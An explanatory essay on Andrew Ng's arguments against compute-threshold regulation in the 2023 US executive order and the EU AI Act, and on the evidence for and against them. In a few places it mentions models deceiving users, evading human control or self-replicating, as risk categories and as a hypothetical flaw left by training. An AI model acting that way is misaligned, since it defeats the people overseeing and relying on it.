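# Andrew Ng's criticism of the Biden AI executive order and the EU AI Act

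## What the two laws asked of companies that build AI models

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research group and the online-course company Coursera, and later founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build software with AI. Since 2023 he has argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying models. He has criticised both US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 (hereafter the 2023 order), and the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since August 2024, on that ground. Much of his writing on policy appears in signed letters in The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, and he has also written social-media posts and a statement to the US Senate. News stories in The Batch close with a short, unsigned paragraph headed "We're thinking". These paragraphs (hereafter Batch comments)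 are evidence of the newsletter's position and only indirect evidence of Ng's own.

### Models, applications and training compute

A foundation model is an AI model that people can adapt to many different tasks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text, mostly by predicting the next word. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and to improve at particular skills, such as writing code. "Foundation model" is the usual term in American debate, but the AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing.

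An application is a product that uses a model for a particular purpose, such as a medical device that reads scans or a tool that helps a bank decide on loans. Both can use the same model. The company that sells the loan tool may not have helped train the model, and the model's developer may never learn that the tool exists.

That distance is greatest with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. People who download them can run and modify the model without asking the developer. Meta released its largest Llama 3 model this way in July 2024. Ng usually calls such models "open source", a term with a narrower meaning in the AI Act.

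Neither law puts its heaviest duties on every foundation model. To pick out the largest ones, both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and both set a compute threshold, an amount above which legal duties begin. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It uses the measure anyway, because it folds a model's size and its quantity of training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. (Whether the number says much about risk is a matter of dispute.)

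The usual estimate is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

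The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

The Llama Team reports the same figure. It is nearly four times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26. So based on compute alone, this model fell under the European rules for the most capable models but not under the American reporting requirement.

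Whether a model reaches a compute threshold depends on both its number of parameters and the amount of data used to train it. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama model would have needed about 41 trillion. The European Commission's worked examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train and one with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23. The smaller model took more operations because its developer used eleven times as many tokens.

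The formula also assumes a dense model, in which every parameter helps process every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the network. For these, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only the parameters active for each token. One model in its comparison, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, that gives 1.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold. Counting all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

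### The 2023 order

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and only about one page covers the reporting duties for developers of large models. Most of the rest assigns tasks to federal agencies. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development, and the Treasury had 150 days to report on how financial institutions should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying primarily to government.

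Section 4.2 of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting duties on developers within 90 days. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in response to the Korean War to secure the production of goods needed for national defence, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *Expansive Reporting Requirements on AI Technologies* (2023). Presidents had since used the act for ventilators and clean energy, and some critics thought such uses went beyond its original purpose.

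The duties applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". Section 3(k) defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were substantially helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards against misuse.

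Under section 4.2(a)(i), these companies had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, along with whatever the company had done to meet safety objectives.

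NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and self-replication. Section 4.2(a) required only reporting, so developers did not need a licence or a passing test result under it to release a model.

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, which a company cannot know when it is planning a training run. Section 4.2(b) supplied a practical substitute. It directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting, and it set interim conditions until then. These covered any model trained using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was a thousand times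 lower, at 10^23.

Section 4.2(a)(ii) separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a sufficiently large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it. The interim condition was a set of machines in one data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Real training runs use perhaps half of a chip's peak speed, so the same work would take about three or four weeks.

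Commerce could change the thresholds without a vote in Congress. Section 4.2(b) required it to update the technical conditions regularly, after consulting the defence, foreign-policy and intelligence chiefs. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule would have made the reports quarterly, kept the 10^26 threshold for models, and raised the networking-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. An AGORA entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy of the rule from that November, lists it as not yet final. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025.

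### The AI Act

The AI Act is a much larger law, and most of it concerns applications, which it calls "AI systems" and sorts by what people use them for. Article 5 bans some practices, such as harmful manipulation and unfair social scoring. Article 6 classes other uses as high-risk, either because the AI is part of a product already subject to EU safety law or because it works in a sensitive field. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among these fields. The loan tool belongs in this high-risk class. Article 50 adds transparency duties, so that a chatbot's users know they are talking to a machine. The bans have applied since February 2025. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

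Chapter V imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, regardless of what anyone later builds with it. The Commission's original draft had no such chapter. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, links the addition to the rapid spread of generative AI.

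Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and its competence at a wide range of tasks, but sets no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even if its training took 10^24 operations. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

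Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under Article 53, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models (Article 53(1)(a));
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits (53(1)(b));
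- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights-holders who opt out of having their work mined for data (53(1)(c));
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training (53(1)(d)).

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually has none of these obligations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and even then it only has to document its own changes.

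The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that could arise from the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, or if the Commission designates it, which can happen even below that threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue at that point that the model does not belong in the class. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when changes in the technology make that necessary.

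The guidelines explain in more detail than the 2023 order what counts toward the 10^25 threshold. Providers must count the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples they discarded. They may leave out safety testing and failed experiments. When they train a small model to imitate a larger "parent" model, they may also leave out the compute that went into the parent, so the small model can stay under the threshold while getting much of its ability from a model far above it.

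Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The 2023 order covered similar testing and security measures, but it required companies to report on them rather than carry them out. Providers can show compliance with Article 55 by following a code of practice or by another means the Commission accepts.

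Article 53(2) partially exempts open-weight models. It lifts the two documentation duties if the model's weights, architecture and usage information are public and its free and open-source licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute it. The European Commission interprets this as excluding models that the provider monetises. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a model as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama does not qualify unless its provider rebuts the presumption of systemic risk.

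Under Article 113, the duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under Article 111(3). The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. The law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model for evaluation, or ask a provider to withdraw it from the market. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes talks with companies as its "first tool of choice", with these powers in reserve.

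| | 2023 order (section 4.2) | AI Act (Chapter V) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Interim thresholds: over 10^26 operations, or over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; separate threshold for computing clusters | Any general-purpose model (indicatively, over 10^23 operations); extra duties for systemic risk, with a presumption above 10^25 |
| **Duty** | Report training plans, security measures, control of weights and red-team results | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; with systemic risk, also evaluation, mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |
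| **Legal force** | Presidential order directing Commerce to require reports under the Defense Production Act | Directly binding EU regulation, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| **Present status** | No longer in force since 20 January 2025 | Applicable since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |

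## Regulating applications instead of models, and the dispute over compute thresholds

### Ng's first response

Ng (2023) replied to the 2023 order within a day, in a social-media post dated 31 October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced most of it in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023). Ng wanted laws to make AI applications safe, fair and transparent, but he objected to the order's use of the Defense Production Act, which in his view distorted AI by treating it as a security matter. He also objected to tying reporting duties to a compute threshold, which he expected to "stifle open source and innovation". He argued that small companies without big compliance departments would eventually cross the threshold because computing power keeps getting cheaper ("Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch"), and that governments tend to make reporting requirements heavier over time.

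Ng presented both of those reasons as predictions. He wrote that the order was not yet stifling startups or open source but seemed to be a step in that direction, and that much would depend on how agencies carried it out.

The Batch comment of 1 November, in *White House Moves to Regulate AI*, was friendlier. It found "much good" in the order but called foundation models "the wrong focus", and proposed regulating applications with known risks, such as underwriting tools, healthcare devices and autonomous vehicles. Ng made a similar argument under his own name a week later, in the letter that opens The Batch's *OpenAI Empowers Developers, AI Risk in the Spotlight, Decoding Schizophrenic Language*, warning that the White House and the participants in Britain's AI Safety Summit were making rules that might slow AI down and limit open source.

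Some other advocates of open models were less worried. Mowshowitz's *Reactions to the Executive Order* also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who thought the order was on balance good news for openness. It required no licences, and its threshold was well above the compute of any open project so far. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reports that no deployed model had reached 10^26 operations as late as July 2024. The order lasted less than fifteen months, which was too short to test either of Ng's predictions properly.

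### The Defense Production Act

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a critical brief by a Yale law student for the Mercatus Center, describes the president's powers under the act. Title I lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. Title III funds new production capacity through loans and subsidies. Title VII contains various other powers, including blocking foreign takeovers and requiring reports from anyone. The 2023 order's reporting duties rested on this reporting power, which is limited to reports that are "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act or that serve a study of how well American industry can support national defence.

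Ng described the Defense Production Act as "typically reserved for war or national emergencies". Mehra's history shows this is only roughly right. President Ford used the act to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, Reagan to direct research on fibre optics, and Biden to increase baby formula production. Congress has also widened the act's definition of national defence several times to include energy production, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure.

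The legal objection is narrower than Ng's. Mehra argues that the reporting power exists to serve the act's purpose, which is securing the supply of things that defence needs, and AI was not in short supply. A member of Congress made the same point at a hearing that the U.S. House of Representatives transcribed, asking: "What does this have to do with defense production?" Mehra adds that judges might apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to find that Congress handed over decisions of great economic or political significance. (Courts have traditionally used that doctrine against agencies' regulations, as she acknowledges, so its extension to this order was uncertain.)

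The brief is weaker where it says the reports rest on vague concerns about ethics and bias. The order defined the models covered by Section 4.2 by their potential for weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control, which are much closer to defence than ethics and bias are. Mehra cites no ruling on the order itself, which President Trump revoked the same month.

Ng's complaint about security language has some support in the statute. The phrase he quoted comes from the White House fact sheet, which The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) reprints. The phrase covers foundation models that seriously endanger the country's security, economy or public health. The statute's definition of critical infrastructure has nearly the same list, so the choice of law probably shaped how the White House described AI.

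The Defense Production Act came up again in 2026, in a way that makes unease about emergency powers easier to understand. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* responds to reports that the defence secretary had threatened to use the act to make the AI company Anthropic remove restrictions on its models. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that different demands under the act raise very different legal questions. Requiring a report is much milder than compelling a company to change its product, and the government could have made the 2026 threat without the 2023 order.

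### The Senate statement and the comparison with motors

Ng gave the fullest version of his argument in December 2023, in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. In outline:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with too many uses to list.
2. Whether it does harm depends on the use. It becomes an application when engineers build it into software for a particular purpose, and only then can anyone work out which outcomes to encourage and which to prevent.
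3. A small model and a large model can both serve the same harmful use, such as giving bad medical advice, generating disinformation or controlling weapons.
4. So the amount of compute behind a model is a poor test of its risk, and governments should regulate applications.

The statement illustrates this with electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor suits an electric car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a powerful blender. Either could go into a dangerous medical device, run machinery in a bioweapons lab or power an armed drone. Ng concludes that it makes sense to regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons, but not motors.

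Premise 3 is true of the harms Ng lists, but it shows only that a small model can be dangerous. Large models could still be dangerous more often or in more serious ways. Ng concedes that people can build more dangerous things with large motors than with small ones. Someone who wants a threshold as a first filter needs only a similar correlation between model size and danger, plus an easy way to check the models it catches.

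There is also a difference between a motor and a model. A motor in a bioweapons lab supplies something that anyone can buy. If a model could supply the expertise that the lab is missing, it would provide the scarce ingredient, and then how capable the model is would matter a great deal. (Whether any model can do this is a separate, factual question.)

Ng's alternative is regulation with two tiers of scrutiny. The first depends on the nature of the application, so a medical device with life-or-death consequences deserves more scrutiny than most software. The second depends on reach, because a company whose chatbot has 100 million users creates far more risk than a research project with 100 testers and can better afford lawyers. He compares this with US workplace-safety rules, which impose more requirements on large employers.

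He also wanted Congress to require the largest platforms to share relevant information with government agencies, academics and journalists without exposing individual users. He would have based this on PATA, a proposed transparency law for social media, but extended it to any company that delivers content to a large audience. He warned, for example, that if a chatbot simulating a girlfriend were manipulating lonely customers for profit, the public might find out only by luck. He also asked for more money for NIST and the Department of Energy, with a mandate to write out realistic risk scenarios and estimate their odds.

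The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent for regulating by number of users. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess systemic risks, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes. This approach works well for harms that grow with the audience, such as disinformation or biased advice, but badly for harms that need only one user, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. The number of users a model will have is also unknown until after its release.

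### Cases that strain the distinction

Ng returned to the subject in a February 2025 letter, *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*. He wrote that AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, because its safety depends on what people do with it. He granted that some other things can be unsafe because of how they are built. An unsafe aeroplane, for example, has a large chance of mishap even with an attentive and skilled pilot.

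Ng could reply that an aeroplane is a finished product, and so counts as an application. The letter lists blenders among the things that should be built safely, and in 2023 he used a blender as his example of an application. That reply would keep his terms consistent, but training could still leave a model with a tendency to deceive its users or pursue a goal that nobody intended. Every product built on the model may inherit the fault, and the company that trained the model is best placed to find it. The laptop analogy can't settle whether models have such faults, which is a question for investigation. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, argued that the most extreme risks come from the model itself and that the law has to address them there. The witness also wanted application-level rules.

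Downloadable general-purpose models fit neither category in the Senate statement, which treats AI technology as something no end-user can yet reach and an application as software for a particular purpose. If someone runs such an open-weight model at home to write malware, there may be no regulated product and no company to inspect. In his reply to Ng, Mowshowitz argued that once the weights are public, somebody will do whatever the model makes possible, and that enforcing rules on its use would mean checking every command people give it. That would be far more intrusive than monitoring a few huge training runs.

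Criminal law still applies to the person writing the malware, and that may be enough for most misuse. But it mainly works after the event, which doesn't help much if the harm is very large. A reporting duty doesn't stop the misuse either, but it gives some warning before the weights are released, while the developer can still decide to withhold them.

Ng's position is hardest to defend when a dangerous ability appears only in the most capable models. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, defended the 2023 threshold by arguing that nobody can write rules for a specific use of an ability nobody has foreseen. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the frontier language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear there first. Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability led the company to restrict access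 in 2026, partly fits that pattern. But experts soon concluded that other companies had similar abilities or would have them shortly, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. If that is typical, monitoring the most capable models gives early warning of dangerous abilities but doesn't contain them for long.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler give the most careful defence of compute thresholds. They agree with Ng that compute is a crude measure of risk. In their account, more compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error at predicting text), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these links is imperfect, so the link between compute and risk is weaker still.

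They favour compute anyway because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test and there are no users to count. It is easy to calculate, and the company renting out the chips can help verify it without seeing the model. It also tracks the cost of training. They estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million in rented chips and one of 10^26 costs about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments, so most startups and university labs are well below the threshold.

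They conclude that a threshold should determine which models get a closer look, and that evaluations of the models' capabilities should then determine which safeguards they need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The 2023 order stayed within this limit, since crossing its threshold triggered only reporting requirements. The AI Act goes further by also requiring evaluation and mitigation.

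A compute threshold addresses Ng's worry about small companies for now, but his pocket-watch argument was about the future. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. At that rate, a fixed amount of compute becomes ten times cheaper in about seven years (3.3 doublings), so a run of 10^26 operations would cost $7 million around 2031. A well-funded startup could afford that, so Ng's prediction looks right if nobody raises the threshold. Both laws allowed the threshold to be raised, but the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal left the model threshold unchanged.

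The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls much faster, because algorithms improve along with chips. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training a model as good as GPT-4 gets about four times cheaper every year. Small companies will therefore be able to train models as capable as today's best long before they can afford 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold would then miss models it was meant to catch, which is the opposite of the problem Ng described. Mowshowitz suggested in 2023 that the threshold might eventually have to be lowered for this reason.

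### The technical case against thresholds

Sara Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that develops models, when she published her critique in July 2024. She argues that governments never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also shows how quickly small models have improved. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

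These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem. They rank models by parameters, but training a small model on enough text can take a lot of compute. They also measure general skill on standard tests, so they don't show that a model far below the threshold can match the dangerous abilities of the best model above it.

Her evidence on the 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models is stronger. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded that threshold of 10^23 operations by a factor of six without seeming any riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. Galactica-120B, which has biological abilities, would probably have escaped it because its developers did not train it primarily on such data.

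Hooker also complained that the laws did not explain how to count compute. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines now explain much of this for the AI Act. Another objection is that training compute does not capture the gains from improving a model after training or giving it more computing power when it answers a question. This objection has become more serious since Hooker wrote. She cites estimates that such techniques can be worth 5 to 20 times the original training compute.

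Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made this a central issue. Ord offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Inference is the computation a model does when someone uses it. If a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, used 10,000 times as much inference on a problem, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 operations.

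That is a rough upper range. Extra inference helps most on tasks where someone can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, and Ord notes that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point. Users also have to pay for the extra inference each time, which he thinks could make open-weight models less dangerous as well as less useful. But his main conclusion partly supports Ng. A threshold that included inference would depend on how people use the model, which the existing thresholds were meant to avoid.

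Developers can also get around a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, extra inference and fine-tuning among developments that erode thresholds, and says fine-tuning typically takes under 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training. Distillation weakens Heim and Koessler's claim that nobody can easily cut training compute without losing capability. It affects containment more than early warning, because somebody has to train the large model first, and a threshold can still catch that training run. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) warns that developers of powerful small models would then mostly decide for themselves whether a release is safe, unless the EU's scientific panel steps in.

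Thresholds may also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that about 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Its range for the lower threshold is wide, from 103 to 306. Current counts are also uncertain. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 rose from 12 to more than 30 in less than two weeks, reaching the higher figure in May 2026. The rise seems more likely to reflect a change in the counting than eighteen new training runs. Counting is difficult partly because Epoch AI finds some candidates by looking for models whose test scores match those of models known to be above the threshold.

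### What the evidence means for Ng's premises

The research supports premise 3 and the first half of his conclusion. Small models can do many of the same harmful things as large ones, the gap narrows as methods improve, and training compute alone is a poor measure of risk. Premise 2 also holds for a large share of AI's harms. Heim and Koessler want rules against discrimination in hiring and education to cover the application as well as the model, and they think most AI regulation should not depend on compute.

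Criticism of compute thresholds does not imply that governments should leave models unregulated. Hooker recommends a threshold that moves with each year's models, and an index that combines several measures of performance. Both would still single out models for scrutiny regardless of how they are used. Similarly, the 2026 order told agencies to set a threshold based on tests of a model's cyber capabilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Using such tests addresses Ng's objection to measuring size, but conflicts with his view that governments should regulate only applications. The tests also require a trained model, so a regulator who wants notice before training begins still has to rely on something like compute.

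## The EU AI Act and the idea of systemic risk

### The dispute of November 2023

Two weeks after his reply to the 2023 order, Ng turned to the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. In his letter of 15 November, which opens The Batch's *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI, Actors Reach Accord on AI* (2023), he wrote that the draft "thoughtfully addresses" several applications, such as tools that sort job applications or predict crime. He criticised it for imposing "onerous reporting requirements" on developers of foundation models, including organisations that aim to release open-source code. France and Germany had just objected to the rules on foundation models, and Ng thought they had good reason.

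Italy took the same side. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), the three governments wanted to exempt foundation models from binding rules and rely on codes of conduct and model cards, which are short documents in which a developer describes a model and its limits. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, presumed they wanted to protect two European developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. It preferred the European Parliament's version, which would have made developers document their data sources, the model's capabilities and limits, foreseeable risks, mitigation measures and test results. These are roughly the kinds of requirements Ng found onerous. A serious developer would already have most of this information, though compiling it for a regulator takes work.

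Spain pushed for a compromise in tiers, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, quotes an open letter that he and other researchers had signed in support of such rules. It estimated that they would cover fewer than 20 companies worldwide, each capitalised at more than $100 million. (The Act's eventual threshold may reach further, since a company worth much less than that could afford a training run that crosses it.)

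The final Act adopted the tiers and kept the idea of a code, but only as one way to show compliance with binding duties. France and Germany therefore did not get their exemption, though smaller developers got much lighter duties than the largest ones.

### The burden on open-weight developers

Ng predicted in his letter that such rules would hold back open-source developers and make it harder for other countries to catch up with the United States.

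The final Act addresses much of the first worry by partially exempting open-weight models. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, though, and the duties on those models suit open-weight releases badly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and then patch or withdraw the model, but no company can do this for copies that people have already downloaded. A company that plans to release the weights has to reduce the risk beforehand, and if it can't, it may have to keep them private. Ng's concern is reasonable for this small group of developers, but a released model can't be recalled, which is also a reason to examine it carefully before release.

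Figures on cost are scarce. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a July 2025 story in The Batch, cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that compliance costs roughly $600,000 to start and another $100,000 a year. That estimate is for a high-risk system, which is an application and so falls under the part of the Act that Ng had praised. For models with systemic risk, the EU's code of practice says only that the work "merits significant investment of time and resources". Ng may be right that the duties on models are onerous, but the estimate doesn't cover those duties.

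Ng's argument about catching up starts from the concentration of AI talent and technology in the United States. If regulation slows the spread of open models, companies elsewhere lose models they could have built on instead of training their own. Meta stopped releasing its multimodal models in Europe in 2024, as The Batch reported in *EU Loosens AI Regulations* (2025). It did so because EU regulators had warned that training on the data of Facebook and Instagram users might break privacy law. The case supports Ng's general point that regulation can keep models out of Europe, but because the warning was about privacy law, it isn't evidence against the AI Act.

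### The claim about the Bletchley summit

In February 2025, Ng wrote in his signed letter *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* that he believed Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had "slowed down European AI development" without making anyone safer, because it wasted time on science-fiction fears. The letter gives no direct evidence for this. It mentions that business and policy leaders at Davos were worried about Europe's "regulatory morass", but their complaint was about regulation in general.

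The timing does not support Ng's case. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than two years before the summit. Two weeks after the summit, France and Germany were trying to remove duties on models. The duties that survived did not apply until August 2025, six months after Ng's letter, so they could have slowed development before the letter only if companies had changed their plans in advance. The United States and China also attended the summit, so it does not easily explain a problem particular to Europe.

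The summit could still have had an indirect effect. The Future of Life Institute opened its defence of the model rules by pointing out that Britain was convening experts on the risks while three EU governments were asking for an exemption. Arguments like this may have swayed the negotiators, but showing that would take evidence from the negotiations. Showing that the resulting rules slowed development would take further evidence.

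There are also other explanations. The Batch's own *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* (2026) describes a report in which Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, argued that Europe's division into 27 national markets prevents its companies from growing as American and Chinese ones do. Ng himself cited America's existing lead in talent in his 2023 letter. Both causes predate the summit. Ng's claim is possible, but he has not supported it. A drop in European investment or model releases after 2023 would support it only if the drop were larger than these causes alone would explain.

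### The code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for models with systemic risk. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, developers of these models must keep identifying and analysing systemic risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, and reduce them. They must also protect the model against outsiders and their own staff. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a cybersecurity breach, and ten to report a death caused by the model.

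*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and Wharton's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the code as quasi-mandatory because those companies may face more scrutiny. Mistral's signature is notable because the governments that opposed model rules in 2023 were thought to be protecting it. Its decision to sign suggests that it could accept the duties, though complying may still have been expensive.

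In its comment on this story, The Batch called the notion of systemic risk "misguided" from a regulatory point of view. It repeated Ng's comparison with electric motors, arguing that limiting a motor's inherent risk would only produce relatively useless motors. It asked the EU to ease the burden on developers of foundation models, especially open-source projects, and to address the practical risks of specific applications.

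Much of the code doesn't fit this comparison. Protecting a model's weights from theft or reporting an incident within five days does not make the model less useful. But mitigation can. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests about viruses, for example, a legitimate biologist could find it less helpful. The comment describes a real drawback of that part of the code.

The Act's definition of systemic risk also addresses Ng's objection that small models can serve the same harmful uses as large ones. It covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, so a harm that any small model could cause equally well should not count. It is less clear how well regulators keep to that definition. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of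 control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as systemic risks. Small models can also manipulate people and produce discriminatory results, so Ng's objection has some force against the last two.

### Who can fix a flaw in a model

Supporters of the model rules also have an argument about the AI supply chain that doesn't depend on catastrophe. Suppose a small firm builds a hiring tool on a model it rents from a large developer, and biased training data makes the model mark down certain applicants. The firm may notice the pattern and try to correct for it, but it can't see the training data or retrain the model. A law that regulates only applications would hold the small firm responsible for a fault it didn't cause and can't properly fix.

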